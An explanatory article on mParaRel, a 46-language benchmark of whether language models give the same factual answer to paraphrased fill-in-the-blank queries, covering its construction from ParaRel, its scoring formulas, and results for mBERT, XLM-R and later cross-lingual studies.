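# mParaRel: measuring whether multilingual language models give the same factual answer to paraphrased questions

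## Background: testing a model's factual knowledge with paraphrased sentences

mParaRel is a dataset of fill-in-the-blank sentences about facts, in 46 languages, with several differently worded sentences for each kind of fact. Constanza Fierro and Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen introduced it in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022). It answers a narrow question: does a multilingual language model give the same answer when only the wording of a query changes? The method comes from two earlier datasets in English, LAMA and ParaRel.

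### Facts, templates and the LAMA test

The facts come from Wikidata, a free database that volunteers edit. Its statements can be written as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Albert Einstein, born in, Ulm). To turn a triple into a sentence, researchers use a template, which is a sentence with one slot for the subject and one for the object, such as "[X] was born in [Y]". Filling the first slot with Albert Einstein and leaving the second empty gives the query "Albert Einstein was born in ___." The papers often call a template a "pattern".

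Queries like this suit masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words. The best known is Google's BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). During training, a program picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each passage at random and replaces most of them with a blank marker. The network learns to predict the original tokens from the text on both sides. The passages came from books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words). The training does not specifically target facts, but a network that has stored Einstein's birthplace will do better on a sentence about it. For each blank, BERT assigns a probability to every token in a vocabulary of about 30,000, and the most probable token counts as its answer. BERT has two main sizes, BERT-base with 110 million parameters and BERT-large with 340 million.

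Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) built LAMA (short for "language model analysis") in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* to measure how many facts a language model picks up. The main part of LAMA covers 41 Wikidata relations with at most 1,000 facts each. These facts come from *T-REx* (2018), which matches 11 million Wikidata triples to sentences from Wikipedia abstracts. Petroni and colleagues wrote one template per relation by hand and kept only facts whose object is a single token, because longer answers bring in extra settings that obscure what is being measured. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it put the right word in the template's blank.

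By that standard, BERT-large got 32.3% of the T-REx facts right, only 10.3 points above the 22.0% achieved by always guessing the most common object of each relation. Its accuracy varied widely between relations, reaching 74.5% on those that pair one subject with one object, such as a country and its capital.

Petroni and colleagues knew that the choice of template mattered and that another wording would sometimes do better. They therefore argued that their scores were a lower bound on a model's factual knowledge, since BERT might complete "Albert Einstein was born in ___" incorrectly but "Albert Einstein is originally from ___" correctly. But if a right answer disappears when the sentence is rephrased, the model may not have stored the fact at all. It may only have learned an association between some words and a place name, a possibility Petroni and colleagues also raised. LAMA uses one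 template per relation, so its results cannot show whether a model has stored a fact or only learned such an association.

### What counts as consistent

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel to test whether models answer paraphrased queries consistently. A model is consistent if it gives non-contradictory answers to near-paraphrases of a query, even if those answers are wrong. For example, a model that gives Vienna as Einstein's birthplace for every wording is consistent, but one that gives the correct answer, Ulm, for one template and Vienna for another is not.

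Near-paraphrases such as "was born in" and "is originally from" do not mean exactly the same thing. Einstein was born in Ulm, but his family moved to Munich when he was a year old, and a biographer could fairly write that he was originally from Munich. Elazar and colleagues accepted near-paraphrases because requiring strict logical equivalence would have left very few templates. As a result, a model's answers occasionally disagree because the templates differ in meaning rather than because the model is inconsistent.

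Different answers to paraphrases of a question contradict each other only if the question has a single right answer. Einstein had one birthplace, so two different cities cannot both be correct. But Greece borders both Albania and Bulgaria, so a model that names one and then the other has made no mistake. Elazar and colleagues therefore measured consistency on 31 relations where each subject has one object. For seven relations where a subject can have several objects, they did the same calculation but called the result "determinism".

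A model's answer can also fit the sentence but be the wrong kind of answer. "Albert Einstein was born in ___" can be truthfully completed with "1879" as well as "Ulm". Petroni and colleagues report that two of BERT-large's top five guesses for where a Philippine television show was created were February and December. A candidate set prevents this by limiting the answers to the objects that the relation has in the data. For "born in", the candidates are places, and the model's answer is the place it scores highest. Fierro and Søgaard add that a candidate set limits the effect of the small grammatical errors produced by inserting names into ready-made templates. It also makes the test easier, so a model that does badly with a candidate set would presumably do worse without one.

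In practice, the measurement is cruder than the definition. Elazar and colleagues state that a city and its country do not contradict each other, so Ulm and Germany should count as compatible answers. However, the score only checks whether the two answers are the same item on the list. In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) found overlapping candidates in 12 of the 30 relations they kept. For example, the "born in" list includes both Glasgow and Scotland, so a model that gives one and then the other loses credit even though the answers don't contradict each other.

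### How Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel

ParaRel has 328 templates for 38 relations (LAMA's 41, minus three that were poorly defined). Elazar and colleagues started with the single LAMA template for each relation. They then added the true paraphrases from LPAQA, a collection of alternative templates that other researchers had generated automatically. Next, they searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both the subject and the object of a known triple, and extracted new templates from those by hand. Finally, they wrote some more templates themselves. Two further experts corrected the whole set and removed any templates they could not agree on.

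Each relation has between 2 and 20 templates, with an average of 8.63. Most of the rewording is mild. The most common change in a sample of 100 pairs, occurring 41 times, was a synonym, such as "expired at" for "died in". Other pairs differ in function words, tense, or whether the verb is active or passive.

To check that the templates mean the same thing, the team filled them with real names and showed graduate students 156 pairs of intended paraphrases. The students agreed that the sentences were paraphrases in 95.5% of cases. They also saw 61 control pairs, which used the same names but expressed different relations, and correctly rejected 98.3% of them. These figures are slightly inflated because the students got a second look wherever their first answer differed from the expected one. Still, there were too few bad paraphrases to explain how often the models' answers disagreed.

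### What English models scored in 2021

The consistency score is the percentage of template pairs for which a model gives the same answer. Suppose a model sees four wordings of the Einstein query and answers Ulm three times and Vienna once. Four wordings make six pairs, and only three of those agree, so the model scores 50% on this fact. The scores below can therefore be low even when a model gives the same answer to most wordings.

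Elazar and colleagues tested BERT and two later masked language models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which beat BERT at many other language tasks. They also included a "majority baseline" that always answers with the relation's most common object. The table shows results for the largest standard version of each model, as percentages averaged over the 31 relations.

| Model | Accuracy on LAMA's template | Paraphrase consistency | Correct on all templates |
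|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 48.1 | 61.1 | 29.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2 | 56.3 | 22.5 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7 | 52.1 | 23.8 |
| Majority baseline | 23.1 | 100.0 | 23.1 |

BERT-large was the most consistent model in the study, but it still gave different answers to nearly four in ten pairs of paraphrases. I think the last column is more informative than the middle one because it shows how much LAMA-style knowledge remains when the wording changes: 48.1% of answers are right on the original template, and 29.5% are right on all templates.

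BERT-large gave a wrong answer under at least one paraphrase for roughly two in five of the facts it "knew" in LAMA's sense. It answered 65.7% of all the facts tested correctly under at least one template, although with eight or nine attempts per fact, some of those answers will be lucky guesses.

BERT-large correctly chose Amsterdam when asked where the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw was born, but it chose Madagascar when the template used "is native to" and Luxembourg when it used "[Y]-born person". Consistency also differed greatly between relations, at 92% for "capital of" and 44% for "owned by". Relations with higher accuracy tended to have higher consistency, but even among facts that BERT-large got right at least once, about a third of the template pairs gave different answers.

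Elazar and colleagues suspected that the newer models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, did worse than BERT because of their training text. Wikipedia makes up most of BERT's training text but only a small part of theirs, and the additional text may contradict Wikipedia or outweigh it. They did not test this hypothesis directly.

The majority baseline, in the bottom row of the table, gives Einstein the same birthplace as everyone else in the data, whatever the template, so it scores 100% on consistency but only 23.1% on accuracy. A higher consistency score can also go with less knowledge in real models. Elazar and colleagues compared versions of RoBERTa trained on different amounts of text, and the one trained on a million words or word pieces was more consistent than the one trained on a hundred million (37.1% against 31.5%) but half as accurate. It was also a smaller network, so the comparison doesn't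 isolate the effect of training data.

### Training a model to be consistent

Elazar and colleagues then tried to train the inconsistency away. They took BERT-base and added a penalty for giving different answers to paraphrases. Simply demanding the same top answer would not work, because the top answer changes in jumps and this kind of training needs a quantity that changes smoothly. So they compared the full set of probabilities instead. If P and Q are the model's probabilities over the candidate set for two templates about the same subject, the penalty is

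D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖P),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when they are identical. Adding this up over all pairs of templates gives a consistency loss L_c, and the model trains on the total

L = λL_c + L_MLM,

where L_MLM is the ordinary loss for filling in blanks and λ sets the balance between the two.

The team trained on just three relations, used three more to choose settings, and tested on the remaining 25. On those 25, consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0%, accuracy rose slightly from 45.6% to 47.4%, and the share of facts correct on all templates rose from 27.3% to 33.2%. The new penalty explains only part of the gain in consistency, because the extra fill-in-the-blank training alone raised it to 60.9%, almost half of the gain.

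Removing the other half of the loss, the ordinary L_MLM term, raised consistency to 80.8% but lowered accuracy to 16.9%, below the majority baseline's 24.4% on the same relations. L_MLM had kept the model's predictions tied to the facts. The consistency penalty doesn't take the right answer into account, so a model can satisfy it by ignoring the wording, and most easily by also ignoring the subject of the sentence, such as Einstein.

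Elazar and colleagues then trained the successful version for question answering, but it did no better than plain BERT on paraphrased questions.

### Later checks and larger models

Hagström and colleagues found some errors in the ParaRel data. The SNES-CD console appeared twice, with Sony as its producer in one triple and Nintendo in the other, which breaks the rule of one right answer. They removed such cases, along with the whole "official language" relation, but BERT-large still scored only 60% on the remaining data, so the duplicates had not been causing the low scores. LLaMA-65B, a text-generating model from Meta with almost 200 times as many parameters, reached 71%. Awkward phrasing in the test sentences, such as "died at Edinburgh", affected every model they tested and accounts for part of the remaining inconsistency.

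Newer studies use ordinary questions instead of sentences with blanks. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that, on average, models gave one consistent answer to about 70–85% of benchmark questions across paraphrases, and two to four different answers to the rest. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models with randomness in their output switched off. On a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% right in the original wording and 38.4% when each question was graded by its most common result across paraphrases. The grade (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differed between paraphrases for 29.7% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out in the overall score. The answers themselves must have varied for at least that many questions, since two different wrong answers receive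 the same grade.

Among six Qwen 3 models in this study, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones were more stable, as was the case with LLaMA. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also more stable, but none became fully consistent. GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 both date from April 2025, so these results don't show how the strongest current models would do.

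## How mParaRel was built and how it scores a model

Fierro and Søgaard built mParaRel by machine-translating the English templates for ParaRel's 38 relations into 45 other languages. Native speakers then checked some of the translations.

### Translating the templates

Fierro and Søgaard used five translation systems: Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and three published research models (mBART, which covers 50 languages; a larger model that covers 100; and OPUS-MT). They gave each system templates with empty slots, such as "[X] died in [Y]". Translating sentences with names in the slots would have produced more natural text, but they would then have had to find both names in each translation and replace them with slots, which they found hard to do reliably.

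A program checked that each translation kept both [X] and [Y], since a template needs both slots. A translation that passed entered the dataset if at least two systems had produced it or if it came from Microsoft. Microsoft's translations didn't need a second system to match them because native speakers had reviewed its output in several languages and found it good. One English template can therefore have two or more translations in the same language, one from Microsoft and another that two other systems produced.

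Fierro and Søgaard also added the templates from mLAMA, an earlier translation of LAMA. Kassner, Dufter and Schütze had made those templates for 53 languages with Google Translate in *Multilingual LAMA* (2021). In the finished dataset, at least two systems agree on 60% of the templates. The other 40% must have come from Microsoft alone, from mLAMA or from the human reviewers.

Agreement between two systems is an imperfect check because both can make the same mistake. In Russian, for example, the verb in "[X] was born in [Y]" depends on whether X is a man or a woman. An empty slot doesn't indicate which, so the systems may all use the masculine form.

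### Names, thresholds and the size of the dataset

The names of people, places and things came from Wikidata, which gives each entity an identifier and lists its name in many languages. If Wikidata had no name for the subject or object in a language, mParaRel omitted the fact in that language. This removes many facts. When Kassner and colleagues translated LAMA's names using Wikidata and a similar Google database, they kept only 43% of the facts in the average language, even after excluding the languages with the worst coverage.

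Fierro and Søgaard kept a language if it met two thresholds. It had to cover at least 23 of the 38 relations (60%), counting only relations that had facts and more than one template, since a single template leaves nothing to compare. It also had to have at least 20% as many phrases as English, where a phrase is a test sentence made by filling names into a template.

Including English, 46 languages passed. On average, a language has 37.13 relations and 343 templates, or 9.2 templates per relation, and individual relations have between 2 and 33 templates. The average of 343 is slightly higher than the 328 templates in the English original because of the alternative translations and the templates added from mLAMA and by the reviewers.

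Fierro and Søgaard's research group, the CoAStaL NLP Group, released the data on the Hugging Face website as *mpararel*, which has between one and ten million rows. Other researchers have turned the data into pairs of nearly identical sentences in English, Persian, Icelandic, Estonian and Swedish. Glocker, Kukk and colleagues used this version, *Minimal Pair mParalel (multilingual)*, in 2025.

### What the human review found

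Fourteen native speakers reviewed the templates in 11 of the translated languages, with two reviewers each for Greek, German and Spanish. They judged whether each template correctly expressed its relation and corrected it where necessary. They could also suggest new templates. Each volunteer received a random half of the templates in their language and spent an average of 50 minutes on them, or about 17 seconds per template for a language with an average number of templates.

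On average, the reviewers judged 16% of the templates wrong and amended another 20%. Fierro and Søgaard deleted the wrong templates and included the reviewers' corrections and suggestions.

An error rate of 16% matters more for consistency than for accuracy, because consistency compares templates in pairs. If errors occur at random, both templates are correct in about 71% of pairs (0.84 × 0.84). The other 29% contain at least one faulty template, and a disagreement there may come from the translation rather than the model.

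Fierro and Søgaard report that correcting the templates raised consistency and accuracy by 1 to 2 points in a couple of languages and barely changed them in the rest. Kassner and colleagues had found similarly small gains in mLAMA, where correcting six German templates raised accuracy from 18.1% to 19.4% and correcting 14 Hindi templates raised it from 5.4% to 6.2%.

This is only partly reassuring, because half of the templates stayed unchecked in languages with one reviewer. Deleting the bad templates from the checked half would lower the share of faulty templates from 16% to about 9%, and the share of affected pairs from 29% to about 17%. If pairs with a faulty template agreed 10 points less often than sound pairs, these deletions would raise the consistency score by only 1.3 points. So faulty templates could be doing moderate harm even where the score rose only slightly, although the languages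 where the score didn't change suggest that the harm is usually smaller.

Nobody checked the translations into the other 34 languages for the paper, so their error rates are unknown. The rates could well be higher for languages where translation systems have had less text to learn from. Fierro and Søgaard left Hindi out of their results because someone pointed out during the paper's review that the Hindi data looked very noisy, according to their research group's code repository, coastalcph's *mParaRel*. The repository still includes the Hindi data.

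### Errors that appear only when the names go in

A template can look fine when empty but produce bad sentences once it is filled in. Kassner and colleagues give the example of "in" before a country's name, which in French is "à Chypre" for Cyprus, "au Mexique" for Mexico and "en Inde" for India, so no single French template fits all three. A reviewer who sees only the placeholders "[X]" and "[Y]" is unlikely to notice this.

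In *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, Semenov and Sennrich (2025) measured how much such errors lower a model's scores. They tested Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on mLAMA, which, like mParaRel, fills translated templates with Wikidata names. They compared these filled templates with whole sentences that Google Translate had translated with the names already in place. The table shows how often the model ranked the correct object first.

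| Language | Filled template | Whole sentence translated |
|---|---|---|
| Czech | 57.9% | 67.0% |
| Russian | 51.2% | 58.6% |
| Ukrainian | 48.8% | 52.5% |
| Croatian | 70.7% | 70.4% |

The gains in Czech and Russian are much larger than any from correcting the templates. Semenov and Sennrich also limited the model to a list of possible answers, so using a candidate set does not remove the problem. They measured accuracy rather than consistency, and they tested a different kind of model than Fierro and Søgaard did. Their result is still a good reason to suspect that some of mParaRel's low scores outside English come from ungrammatical sentences.

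### How a model chooses an answer of several tokens

ParaRel took from LAMA the rule that every object must be a single token, which would have excluded far too much from a multilingual dataset. For instance, mBERT, the multilingual version of BERT, has one token for "Hamburg" but splits the French "Hambourg" into "Ham" and "bourg". Fierro and Søgaard therefore adopted mLAMA's method for answers longer than one token.

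For a candidate of l tokens, the program puts l blanks into the template. The model gives a probability for each token of the candidate in its own blank, and the candidate's score is the average:

p(o|t) = (1/l) × [p(first token) + … + p(last token)].

The program does this for every object in the relation's candidate set and takes the highest-scoring one as the model's answer. All the blanks are empty at the same time, so the model scores "bourg" in the second blank without having "Ham" in the first.

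Kassner and colleagues average the logarithms of the token probabilities, while Fierro and Søgaard write that they average the probabilities themselves. This choice can change which answer wins. For example, if a two-token name has token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, averaging the probabilities gives it 0.455, which beats a one-token name with a probability of 0.3. Averaging the logarithms is equivalent to taking the square root of 0.9 × 0.01, which is about 0.095, so the two-token name loses. The difference between the papers may only be in the wording, because Fierro and Søgaard say that they follow Kassner and colleagues, and the printed formulas look alike.

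### The three scores

mParaRel gives a model three scores for each relation. Let N be the number of facts in the relation and n the number of templates, which makes P = n(n − 1)/2 pairs of templates. For each fact d, count three things: S_d, the number of pairs that received the same answer; R_d, the number of templates that received the correct answer; and C_d, the number of pairs in which both answers were correct. Then, summing over all facts,

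consistency = (1/N) Σ S_d / P,

accuracy = (1/N) Σ R_d / n,

consistency-accuracy = (1/N) Σ C_d / P.

The accuracy formula in Fierro and Søgaard's published paper adds up the correct answers without dividing by the number of facts and templates, so it gives a count. Since the text calls accuracy a percentage, they clearly meant the version above.

As an example, take one fact with four templates, where the correct answer is Paris.

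| Answers | Consistency | Accuracy | Consistency-accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, Paris, Lyon, Paris | 3/6 | 3/4 | 3/6 |
| Paris, Paris, Lyon, Lyon | 2/6 | 2/4 | 1/6 |
| Lyon, Lyon, Lyon, Lyon | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows why the third score is needed. A model that always repeats one frequent word is as consistent as ParaRel's majority baseline, but its wrong answers don't count toward consistency-accuracy. Consistency minus consistency-accuracy is the share of pairs that agree on a wrong answer. In the second row this is 1/6, because one of the six pairs agrees on Lyons.

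For a single fact, accuracy determines consistency-accuracy. If a model answers k of the n templates correctly, its consistency-accuracy is k(k − 1) divided by n(n − 1). Over many facts, consistency-accuracy adds information because it also depends on how the correct answers are spread across the facts. Suppose each fact has four templates and a model gets half of all its answers right. If it answers every template correctly for half of the facts and none for the rest, its consistency-accuracy is 50%. If it answers two of the four templates correctly for every fact, its consistency-accuracy is 17%.

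The reported figure for a language is the average over its relations. Each relation has the same weight, however many facts it contains.

### Why the scores are not comparable with ParaRel's

Elazar and colleagues' combined score requires a correct answer on every template, so the first row of the table above would score 0 in ParaRel, compared with 3/6 in mParaRel. ParaRel also measures accuracy only on LAMA's original template, whereas mParaRel averages it over all templates, including ones that suit the model less well.

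mParaRel uses the same consistency formula as ParaRel but tests a different set of facts. Fierro and Søgaard warn against comparing the two benchmarks' figures directly because they drop every subject that has two different objects in the data, such as the SNES-CD console with its two producers. The evaluation script in the coastalcph repository drops these subjects through an option, so running it without that option gives different numbers. mParaRel also allows answers of several tokens, which adds facts and candidates that ParaRel left out.

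### Can several true answers still count as inconsistent?

A subject in mParaRel can have more than one correct object. Fierro and Søgaard do not report setting aside the seven relations, such as shared borders, that ParaRel scores separately. mParaRel averages 37.13 relations per language, so it must contain most of the seven. Dropping subjects with two objects removes these cases only if the data record both objects.

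ParaRel's data lists Serbia as Albania's neighbour. Elazar and colleagues report that BERT-large answered "Greece", "Turkey" and "Kosovo" to three templates about Albania's borders. Greece and Kosovo are correct. But if Serbia is the only neighbour listed, Albania passes the filter, and mParaRel's formulas count three wrong answers and no agreement.

Including the seven relations probably has little effect on the overall score. BERT-large gave the same answer to 52.9% of template pairs on these relations, compared with 61.1% on the other 31. The average over all 38 is 59.6%, so including the seven lowers the English score by about 1.5 points. Some of that gap may be real inconsistency, since a model can also switch between true and false neighbours.

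The recorded facts can also be wrong. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) reports incorrect answers and translation errors in KLAR, another multilingual collection of facts. The researchers rechecked every object they used against Wikidata, and when a subject had several valid objects, they made a separate entry for each object. mParaRel's reviewers judged only templates, so they would not have caught such errors.

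### Later repairs

Fierro and Søgaard later reused the dataset with two colleagues to study how models recall facts. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024; revised June 2025) uses English and ten other languages and makes three changes to the data.

This study first collected aliases for the objects from Wikidata, because its models wrote their answers freely instead of choosing from a candidate set. Without the aliases, a correct answer under another name, such as "NYC" for New York, would have counted as wrong.

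They also removed queries that contain their own answer, such as "Microsoft Outlook is developed by", because a model can complete these by copying a word. In the English ParaRel data, Hagström and colleagues found nine relations in which more than 20% of the facts have this overlap between subject and object. Models don't always copy, though. BERT-large named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger on all three templates that Elazar and colleagues show.

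The third change affects comparisons between languages most: Fierro and colleagues kept only the facts that exist in all their languages. In the original mParaRel, each language has its own set of facts, because a fact is left out wherever Wikidata lacks a name. A lower score in one language may therefore partly reflect harder facts. mLAMA had the same problem, and Kassner and colleagues addressed it by dividing each language's accuracy by the English accuracy on the same facts.

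For Turkish, Korean, Japanese and Persian, the tests of models that write from left to right used all available facts, not just the shared facts used for other languages. Such models need the blank at the end of the sentence, where these four languages usually put the verb. With that restriction, also requiring shared facts would have left fewer than 1,000 examples.

Making the data comparable reduced its size. For mT5, which can fill a blank anywhere and so needed no exceptions, between 3,748 and 4,124 examples remained per language, while ParaRel had 26,813 facts in English alone. The repairs also did not change the translated templates. This did little harm in this study, because Fierro and colleagues needed only one template per fact to get the right answer from the model. A consistency score, however, uses every template, and they did not recompute it on the repaired data.

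## What mBERT and XLM-R scored, and what comparison between languages added

Fierro and Søgaard tested two multilingual masked language models on mParaRel. mBERT has 110 million parameters and was trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. XLM-R, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, has 560 million parameters and was trained on 2.5 terabytes of web text in 100 languages. They also tested the English-only BERT on the English data, to see whether multilingual models are less consistent in English.

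### The English scores and the full stop

mBERT's extra languages made little difference to its consistency in English. BERT and mBERT each gave the same answer to both templates in 53% of English pairs when the test sentences had no full stop at the end. With a full stop, BERT scored 57% and mBERT 54%. The table gives all three of mParaRel's scores, including mBERT's in Japanese and simplified Chinese.

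| Score | BERT, English | mBERT, English | mBERT, Japanese | mBERT, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, with full stop | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Consistency, without | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy, with full stop | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy, without | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Consistency-accuracy, with full stop | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Consistency-accuracy, without | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

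The translation systems ended some templates with a full stop but not others, so two templates in the same language could differ in punctuation as well as wording. Fierro and Søgaard therefore tested how the full stop affected consistency. It raised mBERT's consistency by 3 points in Japanese and lowered it by 5 in Chinese, so they removed all sentence-final punctuation before comparing languages.

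This treats every template alike, but it also affects how the languages compare. With full stops, mBERT is slightly more consistent in Japanese than in English, and Chinese is 8 points behind English. Without them, all three languages are within 2 points of each other. The full stop carries no information about the fact, yet removing it lowered BERT's accuracy in English by 7 points. A gap of a few points between two languages in mParaRel is therefore weak evidence that a model handles one of them better.

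### Scores across all the languages

Both models had an average consistency of 0.43 across the languages, even though XLM-R has five times as many parameters as mBERT. That average is 10 points below mBERT's score in English. XLM-R's scores varied less between languages, with a standard deviation 8% lower than mBERT's, and it scored much higher than mBERT in some languages, such as Greek.

mBERT was the more accurate model. This surprised Fierro and Søgaard, although Elazar and colleagues had found the same pattern in English, where BERT-base was more accurate than the larger RoBERTa. The explanation that Elazar and colleagues suspected, a smaller share of Wikipedia in the training text, would fit XLM-R too.

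In their abstract, Fierro and Søgaard write that the models are even more inconsistent in "all the other 45 languages" than in English. Their results support a slightly weaker claim. They left out Hindi, so there are only 44 other languages. Their discussion calls consistency very low "especially for other languages than English and Vietnamese", which makes Vietnamese an exception. In mBERT, Japanese and Chinese are also only 1 and 2 points behind English, a smaller difference than the full stop can make. Most other languages must be well below English to bring the average down to 0.43.

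Grammar may be part of the reason. Vietnamese and Chinese nouns don't change their endings, so a name fits into a template without the errors that Semenov and Sennrich found in Czech and Russian. Fierro and Søgaard did not test this explanation.

### Why Japanese looks better than it is

mBERT's consistency in Japanese is 0.52, but its accuracy is only 0.15 and its consistency-accuracy 0.10. Of every 52 template pairs that agree, 42 therefore agree on a wrong answer. In English it is 25 of every 53. Fierro and Søgaard found that the Japanese score is high partly because the model wrongly gives the same frequent word for different paraphrases. When they ranked languages by consistency-accuracy instead, Japanese became one of the worst languages for both mBERT and XLM-R.

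Consistency-accuracy can never be higher than accuracy, so mBERT could have scored at most 0.15 in Japanese, even if it had been perfectly stable on every fact it got right. Dividing consistency-accuracy by accuracy removes this ceiling and gives the chance that a model that is right on one template is also right on another template for the same fact. For mBERT, that chance is about 80% in English, 74% in Chinese and 67% in Japanese. Its correct answers are less stable in Japanese than in English, but the difference is much smaller than its consistency-accuracy scores of 0.10 in Japanese and 0.28 in English suggest.

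### Which differences could come from the data

Languages in mParaRel have different numbers of facts, templates and candidates, and this affects their scores in several ways.

A language with fewer facts usually has fewer candidates, since the candidate set consists of the objects in that language's data. Fewer candidates make agreement by chance more likely. A model that guessed at random would give two paraphrases the same answer 10% of the time with 10 candidates and 1% of the time with 100. The facts are probably easier too. If Wikidata has few names in a language, they tend to be the names of famous people and places, which appear more often in training data.

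The number of templates matters less than how similar they are, because the score is an average over pairs. Some languages have two translations of the same English template, and if these differ by only a word, a model is more likely to give the same answer to both.

A language can also lack up to 15 of the 38 relations. Some relations are much harder than others, so missing ones could raise or lower a language's score.

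These differences could change the ranking of the languages, but small candidate sets and famous names would mostly help the languages with the least data, so they are unlikely to explain why so many languages score below English. Faulty translations, ungrammatical sentences and real weaknesses in the models are more likely explanations. Separating these causes would require testing every language on the same facts with the same candidates.

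### Agreement between languages

mParaRel scores each language separately, so even with perfectly matched data it would not detect a model that contradicts itself across languages. For example, a model that answers "Ulm" to every English template about Einstein's birthplace and "Vienna" to every German one would score 100% for consistency in both languages.

Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, measured this other kind of agreement. In 2020, Jiang and colleagues had taken the facts that mBERT got right in at least one of two languages and calculated the share it got right in both. The highest share was 34%, for English and Dutch. But this method ignores cases where a model gives the same wrong answer in both languages, and the set of facts was different for each pair of languages.

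Qi and colleagues therefore built BMLAMA, which has the same queries and candidates in every language. One version has 6,792 queries in 17 languages and the other has 3,070 queries in 53. Each query has about 10 candidates.

Their score, RankC, compares how a model ranks all the candidates in two languages. For a query with N candidates, let P@j be the share of the top j candidates that the two rankings have in common. The score for the query is

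Σ w_j × P@j, with w_j = e^(N−j) / Σ_k e^(N−k),

where both sums run from 1 to N. Each weight is about 2.7 times the next one, so the top of the ranking counts most. RankC is the average of this score over all queries.

Qi and colleagues give an example in which a model ranks three candidates for the original language of *The Godfather*. The model ranks them Italian, English, Russian when prompted in English, and Italian, Russian, English when prompted in Spanish.

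| Candidates compared | Shared by both rankings | P@j | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | Italian | 1 | 0.67 |
| Top 2 | Italian | 1/2 | 0.24 |
| Top 3 | All three | 1 | 0.09 |

The score is 0.67 + 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.88. The film's original language is English, so the model's top answer is wrong in both languages. This doesn't lower the score because RankC measures agreement separately from accuracy. If the Spanish ranking had been English, Italian, Russian, the top answers would have differed and the score would have fallen to 0.33.

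RankC compares how two languages rank the candidate answers, so a score is not the percentage of questions that receive the same answer. With 10 candidates, two languages that always share their top answer score at least 63%, and Qi and colleagues treat scores around that level or above as high. Two random rankings would score about 16% on average, because they share some candidates by chance.

The models that Qi and colleagues tested were closer to the random level. Over 17 languages, agreement averaged 32.0% for XLM-R, 32.3% for Google's mT5-large and 25.2% for BLOOM-3b, an open text-generating model with 3 billion parameters. BLOOM-3b has about five times as many parameters as the smallest BLOOM model, but its agreement was only 2 points higher than the smaller model's 23.1%. Its accuracy was 26.0%, compared with 21.1% for the smaller model.

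The best predictor of agreement between two languages was how many tokens they share. Over 53 languages, the correlation between shared tokens and RankC was 0.69 to 0.74, depending on the model. The correlation between RankC and how closely related the languages are was only 0.28 to 0.40. Russian and Ukrainian had the highest agreement of any pair in BLOOM-3b, but when asked where David Cameron worked, the model answered "London" in Russian and "Moscow" in Ukrainian. The two versions of that query shared few tokens.

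Qi and colleagues also used English sentences to edit facts in BLOOM-3b. One edit changed Steve Jobs's employer from Apple to Microsoft. The new answer carried over to Spanish and Vietnamese, which had high RankC scores with English. In Hungarian and Greek, which had low scores, the model still ranked Apple above Microsoft. The other queries showed the same pattern, but there were only six in total.

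### When language comes into play inside a model

Qi and colleagues concluded that facts may spread between languages mainly through shared tokens rather than through deeper representations that don't depend on language. Later studies of the models' internal workings found more sharing between languages than this suggests.

Fierro and colleagues used mParaRel's facts and templates to study XGLM (7.5 billion parameters), EuroLLM (9 billion) and mT5-xl (3.7 billion). These models process text in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for every token. The researchers copied the numbers for the last token of an English sentence into the same layer of a run on a sentence in another language and checked how the answer changed.

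For example, they could copy activations from "France's capital is" into the Spanish for "The capital of Germany is". When they did this at certain layers, the model answered "Berlin" in English, taking the country from the Spanish sentence and the output language from the English one. The model could therefore combine an instruction formed in English with a subject read in Spanish, which means that it represents subjects in much the same way in both languages.

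Another test used the same country but different relations, copying from "France's capital is" into the Spanish for "The official language of France is". In the middle layers of XGLM and EuroLLM, this often produced "París", the Spanish name for the capital. The copying had transferred the relation from the English prompt but not the output language. These two models therefore identify the relation first and add the output language later, just before they retrieve the answer. In mT5, both steps happen at about the same layers, so the test couldn't separate them.

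Fierro and colleagues studied only facts that the models got right. They excluded Japanese, Hebrew and Persian for both XGLM and EuroLLM, and Korean for XGLM, because the models gave too few correct answers in those languages. Their results therefore describe only successful recall, in the languages where the models answer correctly most often.

In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) studied failures by testing LLaMA2-7B and BLOOM-560M on KLAR, a dataset they built of 2,619 facts in 17 languages. They traced how answers formed by converting the numbers in each layer into the words the model would have produced from them. When they asked LLaMA2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, its middle layers pointed to the correct answer, "Ottawa", in English, but the answer became "Toronto" in the switch to Chinese. Skipping the last layers' computations with a linear shortcut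 improved both accuracy and agreement between languages.

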